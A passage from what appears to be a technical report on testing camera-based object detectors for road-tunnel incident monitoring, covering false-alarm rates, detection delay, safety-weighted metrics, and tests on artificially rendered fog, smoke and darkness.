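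But the same 5% of wrong frames could all fall within 72 minutes of one day, if a shadow on the tunnel wall looks like a person while the sun is low. Nearly every block in that period would then satisfy the rule. Even with a filter that suppresses repeat alarms for two minutes, the operator would get about 36 false alarms that day.

Requiring more hits or a longer window filters out reflections that flicker for a second, but not a shadow that outlasts the window, and it delays real alarms. For a lasting error, engineers have to address the cause, for example by masking that part of the picture, retraining the detector on it or checking the detection against another sensor.

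### Rare incidents and 21.6 million frames

A target of 0.1 false alarms per camera per day allows one false alarm per 21.6 million frames, since a camera running at 25 frames per second records 2.16 million frames a day. ExDark's test set has fewer than 1,500 images, about as many as a tunnel camera records in a minute. The 9,750 images that Muksimova and colleagues collected for tunnel fires equal six and a half minutes of footage.

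No image set of the usual size can test this target, so a tester has to count alarms over camera-days. The detector can get more than one frame in 21.6 million wrong and still meet the target, because the rule discards brief errors and one long shadow can fill thousands of frames. If false alarms occur at random with an average frequency of λ per day, the chance of seeing none in T days is exp(−λT). For λ = 0.1, this falls to 5% after 30 days. A camera would have to run for a month without a false alarm before the tester could rule out, with 95% confidence, a frequency above the target. Ten cameras could collect the same 30 camera-days in three days, but they would share the weather and the season. If those days were cloudy, the trial would not test the detector in low sun at a portal.

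Because real incidents are rare, even a system that meets such a target can produce mostly false alarms. In a tunnel with 50 cameras, the target allows five false alarms a day. If the tunnel has one real incident a day and the system detects 95% of incidents, false alarms make up 5 / 5.95, or 84%, of all alarms. If the detection rate dropped to 60%, that share would rise only to 89%. An operator who judges the system by its alarms would hardly notice that it had begun to miss four incidents in ten.

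### Detection delay

Scores per frame also hide delay. Suppose a car stops for ten minutes, and a detector misses it for the first two minutes and then finds it in every frame. Its frame recall for that car is 80%. A detector that missed only every fifth frame from the start would also have 80% recall, but it would raise the alarm within seconds instead of after two minutes.

*CaTDet* (2018), which presents a detector for video, therefore measures mean delay, the average number of frames from an object's first appearance to its first detection. Lowering the confidence threshold can shorten this delay but add false boxes, so *CaTDet* sets each detector's threshold to give them all the same precision. The delay still has to be converted from frames to seconds. Ten frames take 0.4 seconds at 25 frames per second, but two seconds in a system that analyses only five frames per second.

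*A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) compared a wide range of video detectors in a similar way. Most of the methods greatly increased the delay while AP stayed almost as high. This is probably because many video methods reuse information from earlier frames, which helps with objects already in view but not with an object that has just appeared. Such a method could raise AP by detecting a stopped car better in later frames, yet take longer to detect the car when it first appears.

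A mean delay also needs a second figure beside it, because an object that the detector never finds has no delay to average.

### Lee and Shin's tunnel system

Few papers on tunnels report both AP and results for whole incidents. Lee and Shin (2019) report both in *An application of a deep learning algorithm for automatic detection*, for a system that monitors footage from ordinary tunnel cameras. The "bad conditions" in the paper's full title are weak light, dark colours and glare from tail lights and warning lights, with no mention of smoke. The system is designed to detect the four events that South Korean rules require tunnels to monitor: a stopped car, a car driving the wrong way, a person on the road and a fire.

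Faster R-CNN, a neural network, detects cars, people and fires, and a tracker links each car's boxes over time. Every 2.4 seconds, a rule compares a car's current box with its earlier one. If their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.9 or more, the car counts as stopped. If the boxes overlap vertically by less than 75% and the car has moved against the traffic, it counts as driving the wrong way. The tracker handles only cars, so a detection alone is enough to flag a person or a fire.

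The stopping rule works only if the box around a stopped car stays nearly still. If the box of a distant car is 20 pixels wide and shifts sideways by 2 pixels, the IoU between the old and new boxes is 18/22, or 0.82, and the car counts as moving. The team stretches the far part of the picture to make near and distant cars similar in size, but this also enlarges the shift. A detector whose boxes shift in smoke could therefore detect a stopped car in every frame without the system raising an alarm.

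The network learned from 70,914 frames out of 45 videos and reached an AP of 0.848 for cars, 0.716 for people and 0.909 for fires. The team then ran the whole system on four videos:

| Event | Length of video | Event begins | System detects it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 126 s | 5 s | 7 s | 2 s |
| Wrong-way driver | 29 s | 4 s | 12 s | 8 s |
| Fire | 64 s | 29 s | 29 s | Under 1 s |
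| Person on the road | 72 s | 50 s | 50 s | Under 1 s |

The system detected all four events within ten seconds, but a higher AP did not mean a shorter delay. People had the lowest AP but one of the shortest delays, and the wrong-way driver took the longest to detect even though cars had a much higher AP. The alarm rules explain these delays better than the detector's accuracy does.

Both sets of results come from training data. Lee and Shin measured AP on the same 70,914 frames they used to train the network, and the four videos were also among the training videos. They acknowledge this and call for trials in a real tunnel. They set no frames aside for testing because frames from one video are so alike, but they could have held back whole videos, though that would have left a smaller training set.

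Detecting four incidents out of four would be modest evidence even with new videos. A system that detects only 47% of incidents would still catch four in a row one time in twenty. To show a detection rate above 95% with 95% confidence, a system would have to detect all of 59 independent incidents. The four videos contain one incident of each type, so the results show that the parts work together and can produce an alarm for each event, but they do not establish a detection rate for any type. The evidence on false alarms is even weaker. The paper does not report how many occurred in the four videos, which total 291 seconds, and even a count of zero would only have ruled out rates above about 890 per camera per day.

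*Self-enhancement of automatic tunnel accident detection (TAD) on CCTV by AI deep-learning* (Lee and Shin, 2019) describes the field trial that followed, on nine cameras in a working tunnel. Together the cameras usually produced up to 40 false fire detections a day, with a peak of about 120, and up to 400 false detections of people, with a peak of 1,000. The network misclassified sunlight at the tunnel entrance, tail lights and the warning lights of work vehicles as fire, and dark, elongated parts of cars, lane markings and the tunnel wall as people. Many of these things recur in the same place day after day.

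After 56 days the team replaced the network with one also trained on about 2,000 images of these mistakes. Over the next 40 days the nine cameras together produced between zero and two false fire alarms a day. A target of 0.1 per camera per day would allow 0.9 a day in total, which falls within this range. The AP for fire was 0.91 with both networks. It could not reflect the improvement because the team calculated it on the old videos, only two of which showed a fire, while the false alarms came from things in the new tunnel.

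The trial is good evidence that a detector with a high AP can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. It is weaker evidence for the size of the improvement, because the two networks ran one after the other and the sun's position at the portal changed between runs. The paper also gives no detection rate for real fires in the tunnel. A network trained to ignore bright patches near the entrance may have become slower to report a fire there, and the AP from two old fires is a poor test of whether it has.

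### Metrics that weight errors by danger

Researchers on self-driving cars have tried to improve on AP in another way, by giving dangerous errors more weight. AP treats a missed parked car far away and a missed car braking just ahead as equally bad. The weighted metrics instead weight each error by how much it matters for the vehicle carrying the sensors (the "ego vehicle").

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure the effect of an error on the car's plans. A neural network, the planner, takes a map and the objects around the car and predicts where the car will be over roughly the next four seconds. It does this once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. The planning KL divergence (PKL) is the difference between the two predictions:

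PKL = Σ D( p(x | o*) ‖ p(x | A(s)) ), summed over the future time steps

Here x is the car's future position, o* the true objects, s the sensor data and A(s) the objects that the detector A reports. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lower values are better. Suppose a person stands ahead and, given the true objects, the planner assigns 90% probability to braking and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the person and the probabilities swap, D is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If it misses a parked car that does not affect the plan, D is 0.

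Philion and colleagues showed people scenes in which PKL and standard metrics differed on which error was worse, and the participants agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This supports the idea that PKL matches human intuition about danger, but it doesn't show that PKL predicts crashes. PKL also depends on the planner, so it can rate a dangerous error as harmless if the planner handles the situation badly.

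The object criticality model calculates the danger directly from positions and speeds. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, assume that the ego vehicle and an object B both keep their present velocity. From this they work out the present distance d, the closest distance r that the two will reach, and the time Δt until then:

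Δt = (distance B still has to cover) / |v(B) − v(ego)|

Each of the three values gives a score between 0 and 1, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the object's criticality:

κ(B) = a κd(B) + b κr(B) + c κt(B)

A score is zero beyond a chosen limit, as *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains in a summary of the model. With a distance limit of 30 metres, for instance, κd is zero for anything farther away. Safety-weighted recall is then, in outline, the criticality that the detector found as a share of the criticality present:

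R = (Σ κ of the objects found) / (Σ κ of all real objects)

If one object has κ = 1 and another κ = 0.1, a detector that misses only the first has a weighted recall of 9%, and one that misses only the second has 91%. Ordinary recall is 50% for both. A companion measure similarly weights precision, because a car that brakes for an object that does not exist is unreliable. When Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied the model to nine detectors, the best detector by the usual ranking was no longer the best in several settings.

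Other metrics concern the box itself. If a box covers only part of a lorry, a planner may treat the rest of the lorry as free road. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, require the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object is. They measure coverage by intersection over ground truth (IoGT):

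IoGT = (area where the two boxes overlap) / (area of the true box)

A box twice as wide and twice as high as the person inside it has an IoGT of 1 but an IoU of only 0.25, so AP at the usual threshold would count it as a false detection. A box as large as the whole picture would also have an IoGT of 1. Liao and colleagues therefore add a distance ratio and keep the ordinary accuracy scores, since a detector could otherwise look safe by always reporting obstacles directly in front of the car. *EC-IoU* (2024) develops a related measure that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car.

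The most elaborate of these metrics dates from December 2025. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, combine the danger from missed objects with the danger from wrongly detected lanes. For a vehicle on a collision course, the criticality C depends on the time to collision, TTC, in seconds:

C = 1 / (1 + exp(3 (TTC − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. The full metric takes the highest of three such values, which also cover near misses and traffic from behind. Pedestrians can change direction suddenly, so anyone within four seconds' walk of the car has C = 1. A second factor I, the severity, comes from statistical models of real accidents and depends on impact speed and, for pedestrians, age. The product w = C × I is the weight of an error, and the object score is:

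S(obj) = 1 − (16 w₀ + 4 w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16 c₀ + 4 c₁ + c₂ + …)

The c values are the criticalities, and the factors 16 and 4 make the worst errors dominate the score. The paper describes the order as increasing, but the factors only have this effect if the largest weight comes first and correctly detected objects have w = 0. On that reading, if a detector finds nine objects with C = 0.1 each and misses one with C = 1 and I = 0.9, the score is 1 − 14.4/17.2, or 0.16, although recall is 90%.

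A power mean then combines this with the lane score:

S = 1 − ( ((1 − S(obj))⁵ + (1 − S(lane))⁵) / 2 )^(1/5)

For scores of 0.2 and 0.9 it gives 0.30, below the ordinary average of 0.55. A last step adjusts the result according to whether a missed object is in the car's estimated lane.

In one simulated scene, the car approaches a junction without detecting a vehicle that is about to hit it from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors, and they did not test whether a score in their lowest band, which they label "high risk of fatality", is associated with more deaths.

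### Testing the weighted metrics

Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared PKL with the object criticality model, which two of the three had created. They used one lidar-based detector and scenes from nuScenes, a public set of recordings from cars in Boston and Singapore. In one version of the data they inserted up to three false cars near the ego vehicle, and in another they removed up to three cars that the detector had found. The study shows how the metrics respond to errors and how far they agree, but not how well either predicts accidents, because no car used the detections to drive.

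Both metrics got worse on average as more errors were inserted, but they agreed only weakly on individual scenes. With the detector's own errors, the linear correlation between them was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.35 after detected cars were removed, and 0.58 when scenes with more than four cars were also excluded.

The two metrics can disagree about the same missed object. In one scene, Rønnestad and colleagues deleted the detection of the nearest car, which was turning left just in front of the ego vehicle. Safety-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, but PKL improved from 3.67 to 3.31 because the planner's prediction without the car happened to be closer to its prediction with all the true objects. PKL therefore needs careful handling. The researchers recommend using the two metrics together, which is reasonable for finding scenes to inspect but doesn't settle which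 one to rely on when they disagree.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) provides the nearest evidence on driving outcomes. It tests 16 lidar-based detectors, two versions each of eight designs, in the same simulated car on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. It compares each detector's scores with its number of collisions and with a driving score that also counts route progress and traffic violations. The study's planner-based metrics measure, in metres, how far detection errors shift the planned path. These metrics resemble PKL in approach, but the study includes neither PKL nor the object criticality model.

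| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average shift of the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Shift of the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The nuScenes Detection Score combines AP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Plain AP did better than both planner-based metrics. A version of AP that gives nearby objects more weight had the highest correlation with collisions (0.955) but predicted the driving score less well than plain AP.

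This result supports AP and is evidence against assuming that a metric must be better because it models danger. But with 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. One version of each design was trained for only half as long, which widened the range of quality and made high correlations easier to get. Schreier and colleagues also tested all the detectors with the same planner, the same confidence threshold of 0.3 and the same rule that an object had to be tracked for four frames in a row. In a tunnel, these settings can determine whether a detector with a good frame score also produces good alarms.

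### A camera that steers nothing

A fixed tunnel camera has no path to plan, so PKL has nothing to compare. In principle, one could replace the car's planner with a model of the operator, who may close the tunnel, send a patrol or do nothing. But building that model and showing that it matches what operators do would be much harder than counting missed incidents directly.

Treating the camera as the ego vehicle does not make the object criticality model fit any better. The model would give the most weight to objects near the camera, although a person 80 metres away is in just as much danger and is harder to detect. Collisions with the camera are also irrelevant. The model's geometry becomes useful if the tester applies it to pairs of road users, such as a stopped car and the traffic approaching it. This requires positions and speeds on the road surface for everything in the picture, which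 the tunnel image sets described so far do not provide.

The time scale would also have to change. A car at 80 km/h reaches a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead in 4.5 seconds, and the *EPSM* formula gives this case a criticality of almost zero. That may be right for a computer that can brake at once, but an operator needs far longer to check a picture and close a tunnel. The lane part of *EPSM* has no purpose here, but its severity model for pedestrians is easier to reuse. If the model's speeds are in km/h, as its coefficients suggest, it puts a 40-year-old's risk of death at 5% when hit at 50 km/h and 84% at 80 km/h. A missed pedestrian should therefore weigh more in a fast tunnel than in a slow one. However, the model covers only collisions, and someone who has left a car in a burning tunnel may be in more danger from the smoke.

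IoGT suits a planner, which has to locate where free road begins. An operator needs to know that a person is in the tunnel and roughly where, so a box that cuts off the person's feet is good enough. Box accuracy matters mainly for the tracker and for rules such as Lee and Shin's IoU of 0.9, which benefit more from a steady box than a large one.

A simpler metric, which Kim and colleagues developed for video surveillance, suits fixed cameras better. Gamerdinger and colleagues set it aside for cars because it doesn't account for how relevant each object is. In its strict form, a detection that takes longer than a set time scores zero, and in its milder form a late detection loses part of its score. A tunnel owner could set a separate limit for each type of incident and count every later alarm as a miss. All four of Lee and Shin's incidents would count as detected with a limit of ten seconds,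 but the wrong-way driver would count as missed if the limit were five.

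## Tests on artificially degraded images

To count late and missed alarms in smoke, a tester needs footage of incidents in smoke, which tunnel owners rarely have. Researchers therefore often take clear, labelled images, digitally add a corruption such as noise, blur or fog, and score the detector again as the severity increases. The original labels remain correct because the objects have not moved, and they include people whom no annotator could have found in the degraded image. Only the corruption changes, so it causes the whole drop in score. How well that drop predicts performance in a real tunnel depends on how closely the corruption imitates real smoke or darkness.

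### Mean and relative performance under corruption

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, turned this method into a standard benchmark. They adapted 15 corruptions that other researchers had devised for image classification. These fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, so every test set yields 75 degraded copies. Developers may not use the 15 corruptions in training, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector performs on types of damage that were not in its training data.

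The main result is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and dividing it by the score on clean images gives the relative performance (rPC):

mPC = (1/15) Σ (1/5) Σ P(c, s), summed over the corruptions c and the severities s

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P is the dataset's usual score, such as AP. Suppose a detector scores 0.80 on clean images and is then tested on two corruptions at two severities each. It scores 0.70 and 0.50 in fog, and 0.60 and 0.20 with noise. The averages are 0.60 and 0.40, so the mPC is 0.50 and the rPC is 62.5%. A second detector with a clean score of 0.60 and an mPC of 0.45 has a higher rPC, 75%, although it scores lower on clean images and, on average, on corrupted ones. Reporting rPC without mPC can therefore favour the worse detector.

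Faster R-CNN, the type of network that Lee and Shin used in their tunnel system, lost between 40% and 67% of its score:

| Dataset | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Cityscapes has many small objects, as does the far end of a tunnel camera's picture.

A detector can have a higher rPC without being more resistant to image corruption. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on COCO with four different backbones (the part of the network that extracts image features). Scores on clean images ranged from 36.3 to 41.3, and corruption lowered each version's score by about 18 points. The rPC rose from 50% to 57% only because the same loss is a smaller share of a higher score.

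The severity levels have no physical unit, and level 3 of one corruption is not equivalent to level 3 of another. Fog and brightness change nearly every pixel but leave the edges of objects in place, and they harmed detection less than impulse noise, which alters only a few pixels. An image that looks badly degraded to a person may therefore be easy for a detector, and vice versa. For a tunnel, it makes sense to leave out snow and frost and report results for each of the other corruptions separately.

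### Newer detectors and thermal images

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) applies the method to 61 object detectors. It uses the 15 corruptions and others that account for the scene's geometry, such as fog that thickens with distance. Its main measure is each detector's lowest score under any corruption at a given severity. This suits safety work better than a mean because good results on JPEG compression cannot make up for failure in fog.

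Detectors with higher clean scores also tended to have higher worst-case scores, but worst-case scores have improved more slowly over the years than clean scores. Transformer backbones, a newer network design, did better than most older ones, while the number of parameters mattered only moderately. At severity 3, however, all the detectors had very low worst-case scores. The paper attributes this to a few of the geometric corruptions, including fog and two types of motion blur, under which the detectors seem to fail completely. For a tunnel, the failure in fog matters more than the ranking.

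Figures from two studies may not be comparable even when both use the same corrupted images. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors that search for whatever a text prompt names. It used the corrupted COCO images only at the lowest severity, and the prompt for each picture listed the types of object it contained. Both choices made the test easier than the real task, where a tunnel system is not told in advance that there is a person in the picture. The three models' scores still changed considerably.

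Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, extended the benchmark to thermal images. One of their test sets, LLVIP-C, comes from surveillance cameras and has labels for pedestrians only. The team used 14 corruptions at the highest severity, so their mPC is a harsher average than the 2019 one. They compared a Faster R-CNN trained on colour photographs, the same network after further training on thermal images, and a network whose internal weights are the average of those two. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, in per cent:

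| Test images | Colour training only | Further thermal training | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.2 | 93.7 | 96.1 |
| Pixelation | 4.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
| Fog filter | 59.6 | 50.9 | 84.5 |
| Higher brightness | 41.8 | 35.4 | 82.1 |
| Lower contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| mPC | 41.0 | 56.4 | 75.1 |

Further training on thermal images raised the clean score by 22 points, but the resulting detector found nobody when the contrast was low. This zero is not apparent from the mPC of 56.4. In a tunnel fire, low contrast is the most relevant of these corruptions, because people can blend in with heated walls. Giving the thermal network a weight of 20% in the average raised the low-contrast score to 50.6 and lowered the clean score by about two points. Medeiros and colleagues found this by trying several weights on the test images, so a user would have to confirm it on other footage.

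The fog result is harder to apply to real smoke, because the filter adds the same kind of haze to thermal images as to photographs, whereas real smoke affects the two differently.

On their other set, FLIR-C, the team used severity 2 because level 5 was too strong for the lower-quality images. Reducing the contrast lowered the thermally trained detector's score from 77.6 to 75.5 points. The two sets contain different images, so their results cannot be treated as points on one curve. But a detector may well go from nearly unaffected to useless between two test levels, and a mean score does not show where this happens.

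### Searching for the point of failure

*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, February 2026) proposes a search for the intensity of degradation at which a detector first fails. The program runs the detector on a clear image and stores the result. It then adds a degradation such as fog in steps of 2.5% from 0 to 100% and runs the detector again at each step. The search stops when the object's class changes or its box no longer overlaps the original box enough. The average of the stopping intensities over all images is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC), and higher is better.

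The test used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. A public image-editing library added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness. Four pretrained detectors took part, one of them from the Detectron2 software library:

| Detector | Fog (standard deviation) | Sun flare | Darkness | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70% (18) | 84% | 99% | 72% |
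| YOLOv11s | 61% (28) | 53% | 91% | 43% |
| YOLOv5s | 59% (26) | 50% | 89% | 43% |
| Detectron2 | 54% (25) | 55% | 89% | 40% |

The paper aims to find where detection drops below the required safety level, but it counts a failure only when the detector's output differs from its output on the clear image. If the detector missed a person in clear air, missing the same person in fog would count as a success. The program also follows only the best-recognised object in each picture, so if that object is a large car nearby, a distant pedestrian can disappear without affecting the result.

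Pettersen and Zhu treat 70% fog as the limit above which relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous. That is too high for a safety limit because it is an average, and on many images the detector fails in lighter fog. If the failure points were roughly normally distributed, the detector would fail on 5% of the images before fog reached 70 − 1.645 × 18.4, or about 40%. The same calculation gives 16% for YOLOv11s. Pettersen and Zhu do suggest combining the average with the standard deviation, and for a tunnel the low percentile would be more useful than the average.

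No one can yet say what visibility on a road corresponds to 40% fog, and Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that users would have to convert the paper's intensity scale into a visibility range. The detectors' confidence also doesn't always fall steadily as intensity increases. With snow, it dropped sharply at the first step and then recovered at higher intensities, which they attribute to the snow filter. A first failure may therefore be an isolated dip, and they leave open whether detectors that fail at one intensity also fail at every higher one.

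The darkness result is the least convincing. The detectors' confidence scores hardly fell until the images were 90 to 95% darker, and the paper concludes that the detectors can work effectively at night. But darkening a well-exposed photograph on a computer also reduces its noise, while real night images are noisy. In the 2019 study, Faster R-CNN trained on daytime images lost 28% of its score on real night images.

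A tester could use the same search to find a limit for a tunnel, with a different criterion and scale. The program would add smoke with an extinction coefficient K of 0.01 per metre, then 0.02 and so on, and count how many labelled people the detector finds at the confidence threshold used in operation. If the owner requires a recall of 90% and the results are 97%, 95%, 92%, 84% and 91%, the limit is K = 0.03. Recall is above 90% again at K = 0.05, but as the smoke thickened to that level, it would first pass through K = 0.04, where the detector misses too many people.

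Pettersen and Zhu also tested detectors that a student racing team uses to find traffic cones. Training on images with artificial bad weather raised the mean AFFC from 83.9% to 89.6%. Further training did not raise it, and resistance to snow fell. The training covered the same seven conditions as the test. Such a gain would not count under the 2019 benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions, because the network may have learned to recognise the filter instead of coping better with weather in general.

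### Image filters and fog rendered from distance

The simplest fog filter blends every pixel with the same amount of white or grey. A more realistic program applies the scattering model from the report's first section to each pixel, which requires knowing the distance to everything in the picture. With K = 0.03, a person 10 metres away keeps 74% of their contrast, while a car 80 metres away keeps 9%. A filter that halves contrast everywhere removes too much from the person and far too little from the car.

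NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, a tutorial for a robustness-testing toolkit, shows how easily uniform haze can be mistaken for haze that thickens with distance. The toolkit's haze function accepts a map of distances, but if the user provides none, it treats the whole scene as equally far away. The tutorial makes a rough map for its sample pictures but passes none when it runs a small YOLO model on one street scene at 30 haze strengths. The model's score falls to zero at a strength of about 2.5. The tutorial says nearby cars are still detected in heavier haze because the haze depends on distance. The haze in this run was uniform, however, so those cars were probably detected for longer because they were larger. Readers of a published fog test should check which kind of haze the tester used.

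Foggy Cityscapes is a widely used image set with synthetic fog rendered according to distance. In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, the score of Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2 at K = 0.005, 25.1 at K = 0.01 and 18.7 at K = 0.02. By the 3/K rule, visibility at these three levels is 600, 300 and 150 metres. The detector therefore lost about half its score in fog that a driver would find unpleasant but manageable. Smoke with K = 0.1 is five times as dense as that fog.

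Smoke is easier to render for a fixed tunnel camera than for one on a car, because the road and walls don't move and a surveyor can measure their distances once. A vehicle's distance can then be worked out from where its wheels touch the road. With these distances, a tester can add smoke of a known K to the tunnel's own footage.

The rendered picture will still have too little noise. Suppose a car differs from the road behind it by 40 brightness levels and the camera's noise is about 2 levels. Smoke that leaves 5% of the contrast reduces the difference to 2 levels. The formula shrinks the noise in the photograph by the same factor, to 0.1, so apart from rounding errors the car stands out as clearly as before. A real camera adds most of its noise after the light has crossed the smoke, so the noise would stay near 2 levels, as large as the car's remaining contrast. A fair test therefore has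 to add noise after applying the smoke.

### Agreement with real conditions

Results on artificially degraded images are useful for choosing a detector if the detector that does best on them also does best in real bad conditions. Michaelis and colleagues provide some evidence on this, but only for one detector trained in three ways: on ordinary images, on copies repainted with the textures of paintings so that the detector relies more on shape, and on both. They took the real images from BDD100K, a set of driving videos, and for these tests trained the detector on the set's clear-weather or daytime images.

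| Training images | Corrupted Cityscapes (mPC) | Rendered fog, K = 0.02 | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Repainted | 14.7 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.2 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Training on both ordinary and repainted images gave the best results in every test condition, which supports using the benchmark to choose the best training method. Training on repainted images alone beat training on ordinary images alone under artificial corruption and in dense rendered fog, but did worse in real snow and at night. The advantage of combined training over ordinary training also shrank, from 41% on the artificially corrupted images to 5% at night and 3% in snow.

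Severity probably explains much of the reversal. Training on repainted images lowers the score on clean images, so it is worthwhile only when the pictures are very bad. In the thinnest rendered fog, it also did worse than ordinary training (26.2 against 30.2). The real weather was mild by comparison. Many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, and the score on them was almost the same as in clear weather. A ranking is therefore more likely to carry over to real conditions if the artificial damage is about as severe as the real damage will be.

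*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports a strong correlation between results under artificial and real conditions, but only for models that assign a class to every pixel. Its tests of object detectors use only artificial corruption. Neither study includes real smoke, so the argument that a ranking would hold in a tunnel fire relies on analogy with night, snow and rendered fog.

### Layers, plumes, flames and soot

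Even well-rendered fog has the same density everywhere, which is rarely true of smoke in a tunnel. Suppose a camera hangs 5 metres above the road, and smoke with K = 0.3 fills the space from 4.5 metres up to the ceiling at 6 metres. The line of sight to a person's waist 60 metres away passes through only 7.5 metres of smoke, and 11% of the contrast remains. The same amount of smoke spread evenly over the tunnel's height would have a K of 0.075 and leave 1%, so uniform fog would make the person much harder to see than the layered smoke does. A thin layer just above the camera barely affects the view, but the picture can deteriorate quickly once the layer sinks a little further.

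Smoke also moves, so a plume may hide a person for three seconds and then reveal them for one, and the detector's errors come in runs. Tests on single images with still fog can't measure this. For video, the program has to move the same smoke from frame to frame, because a new random pattern in each frame would make the errors more independent than they really are. Tests with still fog also miss the false alarms that drifting smoke causes in older analysers.

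Fog models usually assume a pale, evenly lit haze, whereas black smoke mainly darkens the picture. Near the fire, flames light the smoke from inside, making it bright and flickering, and the camera may shorten its exposure in response. To reproduce this, a tester would have to add the flame to the scene before simulating the camera's exposure.

Soot on the housing window affects images like any other dirt, and it stays after the smoke clears. A tester can add it to test images as a separate layer, but needs pictures taken through sooty glass to know what it should look like.

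### Dehazing and brightening before detection

Many developers try to repair the picture before the detector sees it. A dehazing program estimates the brightness A of the veil and the fraction t of the light that got through, and then solves the scattering model for the clear picture:

J = A + (I − A) / t

If t, the fraction of light from a car that reaches the camera through the haze, is 0.05, a dehazing program multiplies both the remaining contrast and the noise by 20, so the car stands out from the noise no better than before. Dehazing can still help if the result looks more like the images used to train the detector.

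A wrong estimate can do harm, especially in clear air. Suppose A is 240 and the program estimates t as 0.8 although there is no fog. A dark coat with a brightness of 40 becomes 240 − 200/0.8, or −10, and the shadow behind it, with a brightness of 30, becomes −22.5. The image cannot store negative values, so both turn black and the coat can no longer be distinguished from the shadow.

Kumar (2024), in *Perceptual Piercing*, tested dehazing for smoke, fog and haze, with delayed aircraft at airports as the original motive. In his own method, a small YOLO model first marks likely objects, a program called AOD-NetX dehazes mainly those regions, and a large YOLO model makes the final detections. If the small model misses a person in the fog, the dehazer may therefore pay little attention to the place where help is most needed. These are the results on Foggy Cityscapes for the large model YOLOv5x:

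| Treatment of the image | mAP, clear images | mAP, rendered fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.485 |
| AOD-Net, an existing dehazer | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| AOD-NetX | 0.490 | 0.615 |

AOD-NetX raised the score in fog by 13 points but lowered it by 7 on clear images. *From Fog to Failure* (2025) also reports that dehazing can harm detection on clear images. But some of Kumar's figures are hard to explain. AOD-Net helped more on clear images than in fog, and the system with AOD-NetX scored higher in fog than the detector without dehazing did in clear air. The gains need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

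The gains from dehazing also disappeared on other images. On a set of real hazy photographs, YOLOv5x scored 0.666 without dehazing and less with either program. Both programs also lowered its score on a second set of artificially hazed photographs, from 0.694 without dehazing, so the move from artificial to real fog can't be the only cause. The dehazers were trained on Foggy Cityscapes and may not have suited other scenes. On the second artificial set, AOD-NetX restored pictures that were closer to the clear originals than AOD-Net's, yet using it lowered the detection score. A better-looking picture is therefore poor evidence of better detection. The effect also depends on the detector, since Kumar reports a general improvement with AOD-Net for YOLOv8x.

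Programs that brighten dark images have similarly mixed results, ranging from little or no gain on ExDark to a large gain on the pictures of damaged bridges.

The air in a tunnel is clear nearly all the time, so a dehazer that always runs will mostly process images that don't need it. Losing 7 points on those images may outweigh a gain during a rare fire, especially since the stopped-vehicle alarm should sound before there is any smoke. The system could turn on the dehazer only when it measures a loss of contrast, or it could run the detector on both the original and dehazed images and combine the results. Running the detector twice doubles the computing time and may add false alarms. With either option, the tester has to score the detector and dehazer together, on both clear and smoky footage, at the confidence threshold the system will use in the tunnel.

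## Experiments in real smoke, fog and darkness

Rendered fog leaves out the heat, layering and soot of a real fire. Physical experiments can include them, but they are expensive, and several of the published ones consist of only one or two runs. Some experiments measure what reaches the sensor, others run an object detector on the images, and tests of fire detectors measure how long the alarm takes to sound.

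### Burning tyres in an Austrian railway tunnel

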